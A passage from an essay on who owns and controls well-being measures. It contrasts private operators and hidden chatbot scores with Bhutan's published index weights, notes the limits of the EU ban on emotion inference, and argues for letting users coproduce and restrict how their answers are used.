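Ownership matters because a private operator can keep the questions, the formula and the results to itself. Bhutan's government publishes the weights in its well-being index, so citizens can argue about them and researchers can recalculate the index. Users of a chatbot that maximizes a company's own well-being score might not know that the score exists. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such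 as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to a system that reads an employee's messages or asks how satisfied she is.

Coproduction would at least let users see and dispute the measure. A group of job seekers might tell an employment service to track whether people get help with benefit appeals, and forbid it to use their answers to decide who gets a training place. The tracking would be of little use without that ban, because people stop being candid when their answers can be used against them. Statistics offices promise confidentiality partly for this reason. An employee who suspects that her manager reads the scores will report a high one however her year has gone.
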